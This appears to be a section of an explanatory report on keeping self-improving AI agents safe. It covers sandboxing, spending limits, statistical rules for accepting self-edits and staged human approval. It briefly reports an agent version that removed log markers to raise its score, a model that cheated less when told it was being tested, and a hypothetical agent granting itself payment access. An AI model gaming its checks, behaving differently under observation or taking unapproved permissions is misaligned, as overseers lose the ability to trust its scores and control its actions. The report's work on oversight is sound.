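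A rollback cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends spending limits, permissions that expire, and authorization for actions with serious consequences. It also says that an agent must not gain permission to use a capability just by creating it. If the stock-ordering agent writes itself a tool for paying suppliers, the harness should not give that tool access to the bank account until a person approves, even if the tool passes its tests.

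The Darwin Gödel Machine ran every version in a sandbox with a strict time limit and was confined to improving its coding scores by editing its own code. Those precautions protect the host computer during the search. They give less assurance about how the finished agent will behave, because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less often when its context included one line stating that it was in a benchmark. A good record in the sandbox therefore supports a limited trial in real work but not full access.

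### Rules for accepting a change

Even with an honest evaluator, an agent needs a rule for when a result is good enough to keep. The strictest rule is to require proof that a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with a problem-solving method, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment, and the utility it should maximize. The program rewrites its code when it proves that making the rewrite now gives more utility than leaving the code alone.

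If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still search for something better. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best choice available under the axioms, not just a small improvement. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search. No part needs protection because each change must first meet the standard set by the code it replaces.

However, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. A program might prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output in less time, but nobody can write axioms from which it could prove that a new sentence in a prompt will help a language model fix software. This practical problem is much more basic than Gödel's result that any consistent formal system with ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A proof also shows only that a change improves the stated utility. If that utility counted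 only sales, the machine could prove that lying to customers was an improvement.

Most systems use a much looser rule and keep a change if the benchmark score goes up. To see what this does, suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, and it tries 50 edits that have no effect at all. It tests each edited version on 100 tasks. The standard error of one score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of 50 is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The best edit will therefore appear to gain 2.25 × 4.9, or about 11 points, and the agent will seem to have gone from 40% to 51%.

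| Useless edits tried | Apparent gain with 100 tasks | Apparent gain with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 11.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |

The effect is smaller when failures cluster in certain tasks, as they do for real agents. If the agent always solves 20 of the 100 tasks, never solves 40, and has an even chance on the other 40, its average is still 40%, but the best of 50 useless edits gains only about 7 points. Luck of this size could easily explain Meta-Harness's gain of 1.7 points on 89 command-line tasks, but it can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench.

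A fresh test set corrects the error. If the winning version and the original both run on 100 new tasks, each will score 40% on average, because the luck that made the edit win doesn't carry over. A single comparison is still noisy, with a standard error of 6.9 points, so confirming a real gain of 5 points would take nearly 800 tasks per version. The test set stays fresh only while nobody uses it to choose between versions. If the agent repeated the search ten times and kept the winner with the best score on the 100 new tasks, that score would be about 7.5 points too high.

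Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found the same pattern in practice. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored better on a small set of questions reused every round. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average error, though a single estimate was typically still off by about 6 points.

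The position paper's two-case rule for new skills is also weaker than it sounds. If the agent already solves 40% of such cases without help, a useless skill has a 16% chance of passing and entering the library.

### Demanding statistical evidence

A third approach is to accept an edit only when the evidence makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats the test as a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only those that exactly one of them solves. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when the old one wins, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20.

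For a useless edit, each bet is fair, so the stake stays at 1 on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. To reach 20 and pass, an edit needs eight wins in a row, or ten wins if it loses once.

Shawn compared PACE with the usual rule on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts. When there was one real improvement among useless edits, the usual rule accepted it along with other changes, and 30% to 42% of all the changes it accepted brought no gain. PACE accepted only the real improvement. When there was no real improvement, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and PACE accepted almost none.

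The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, though. Over 50 useless edits, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 92%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk for the whole run instead. One of their schedules gives the kth test an error allowance of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances add up to at most δ even if the run never ends. With δ at 5%, and PACE's bets as the test, the evidence required grows like this:

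| Test number | Allowed chance of error | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 19 |
| 50 | 0.002% | 27 |

In one experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. With a quick check of eight samples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. The full procedure used about 8.9 times as many evaluations, but none of its 2,000 runs accepted such a change, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%.

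The whole-run limit itself added little there, because a constant 5% limit on each test also produced no errors, at a lower cost. In four simulated settings, the whole-run limit did reduce errors, but the final results were worse because it rejected more of the useful changes. Wu and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't limit how bad a rare failure can be.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction because an accepted edit can change the conditions it will meet, but it does not prove that the combination is safe.

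Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules, including PACE's, and found that over a whole run none reliably beat keeping any improvement. A statistical rule makes an agent's reported progress more believable and prevents pointless changes, but it won't necessarily produce a better agent. Such a rule is easier to justify for changes to safety rules, where a wrong acceptance may do more harm than a missed improvement.

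| Rule | What it requires | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Axioms for the agent, its environment and its goal | Rejects almost every practical change |
| Statistical confidence | Fresh tasks and a protected test | Misses small improvements |
| Higher score | One benchmark run | Accepts luck as progress |

### Does self-improvement depend on the other two requirements?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search produced an agent much better than its starting one, even though the starting agent failed most of its tasks and no single version kept running as a continuous agent. This is a counterexample to the position paper's claim that self-improvement "constitutively depends" on reliability and lifelong running, if that claim is taken literally.

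The surrounding program had the properties that the agent lacked. It kept the archive, ran the tests and chose which version to edit next, and the agent could not change any of this. Without the archive, most of the gain disappeared. Self-improvement therefore does depend on these properties, but as properties of the whole system. Von Neumann's idea of building reliable machines from unreliable parts also applies here, as long as the part that keeps the records and counts the results is reliable.

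The claim is more convincing for *safe* self-improvement. The version that removed the log markers had improved its score, and the search treated it as a success. Neither the archive nor the selection rule could correct this, because both relied on the score.

This also qualifies the advice to build reliability first. Engineers can let an agent propose changes in a sandbox before it is reliable, but they need reliable tests and records before they let it keep any.

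### Does the evaluator matter more than the model?

A reward model scores an agent's behavior during training. Wang and colleagues call its quality the "binding constraint" on self-improvement, and they expect work on it to help more than equal effort on scaling up the agent's own model. The claim extends naturally to any evaluator.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Three models revised their own harnesses on a set of command-line tasks. When they had no test results and had to judge their own work, their average success rate fell slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Simply making several attempts and letting the model pick one did better, at 72.3%.

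Even with accurate feedback from real test results, however, the models didn't find harness changes that carried over to new tasks. The average score rose from 67.6% to 69.7% on the tasks that had guided the revisions. But when the researchers developed harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them using 10 more and tested on 34 others, the average stayed at 63.2%.

The results were much better in video games, which gave detailed feedback throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 on 25 puzzle games when it revised its memory, skills and tools as it played, up from 43.3 with a fixed harness and the same number of actions. That fits the claim, but the games also left more room to improve and depended more on good tools, so feedback may not be the only reason for the better results.

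Hu and Tang's experiments are more direct because they changed the size of the evaluation set while keeping the task the same. A larger set led to bigger real gains on a question-sorting task but not on grade-school math. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed instructions were better than the current one. A perfect evaluator could have rejected the rest but not supplied better proposals.

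Either the model or the evaluator can therefore limit self-improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) takes a similar position. It derives a ceiling on performance from the quality of verification and evaluation, but also proposes a way to diagnose whether a system lacks good proposals or good checks. The position paper is right that a weak evaluator makes apparent gains untrustworthy, but no good evidence supports its general ranking of the evaluator above the model.

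### When safeguards block useful changes

A serious objection to freezing the evaluator and the approval rules is that the agent can't fix them when they are wrong, and evaluators often are. Nearly half of the original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, so an agent that learned from them would have learned some wrong answers. Fixed procedures can also hold an agent back. The Darwin Gödel Machine could make progress on paper review only after people adapted its instructions by hand.

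If the agent could edit its evaluator freely, nobody could compare its scores over time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can record every update and still fail to show a decline if the criterion for choosing updates has also changed. Wu and colleagues likewise don't let their system use evidence gathered under an old rule to authorize a change to that rule.

Staged approval is a reasonable compromise. The agent may propose any change, but the more authority a change involves, the more evidence and human review it needs. Suppose the stock-ordering agent proposes that orders under $100 should no longer wait for the manager:

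1. The harness applies the new rule to past orders in a sandbox and lists every case where it disagrees with the manager's decision.
2. For the next few months, the rule only records what it would have approved, and the manager still decides.
3. If the results are good, the manager lets the rule approve small orders from known suppliers, up to $500 a week.
4. The permission expires after a month unless the manager renews it.

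If the manager rejected none of the 200 orders that the rule would have approved in the second stage, the true share of bad approvals is probably below 1.5%. The weekly limit caps the loss if that estimate is wrong.

If the agent finds a faulty test in the evaluator, it should report the test with evidence of the fault, and a person should decide whether to correct it. If the test is corrected, the harness has to score the old and new versions of the agent again, because their earlier scores aren't comparable with scores on the corrected test.

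Staged approval slows useful changes without ruling them out. Its weak point is the reviewer, who may approve requests without reading them if there are too many. No experiment described here has measured how many useful changes staged approval delays or how many harmful ones it stops. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends measuring both the attacks that get past a defense and the extra work it causes, and staged approval should be evaluated the same way.
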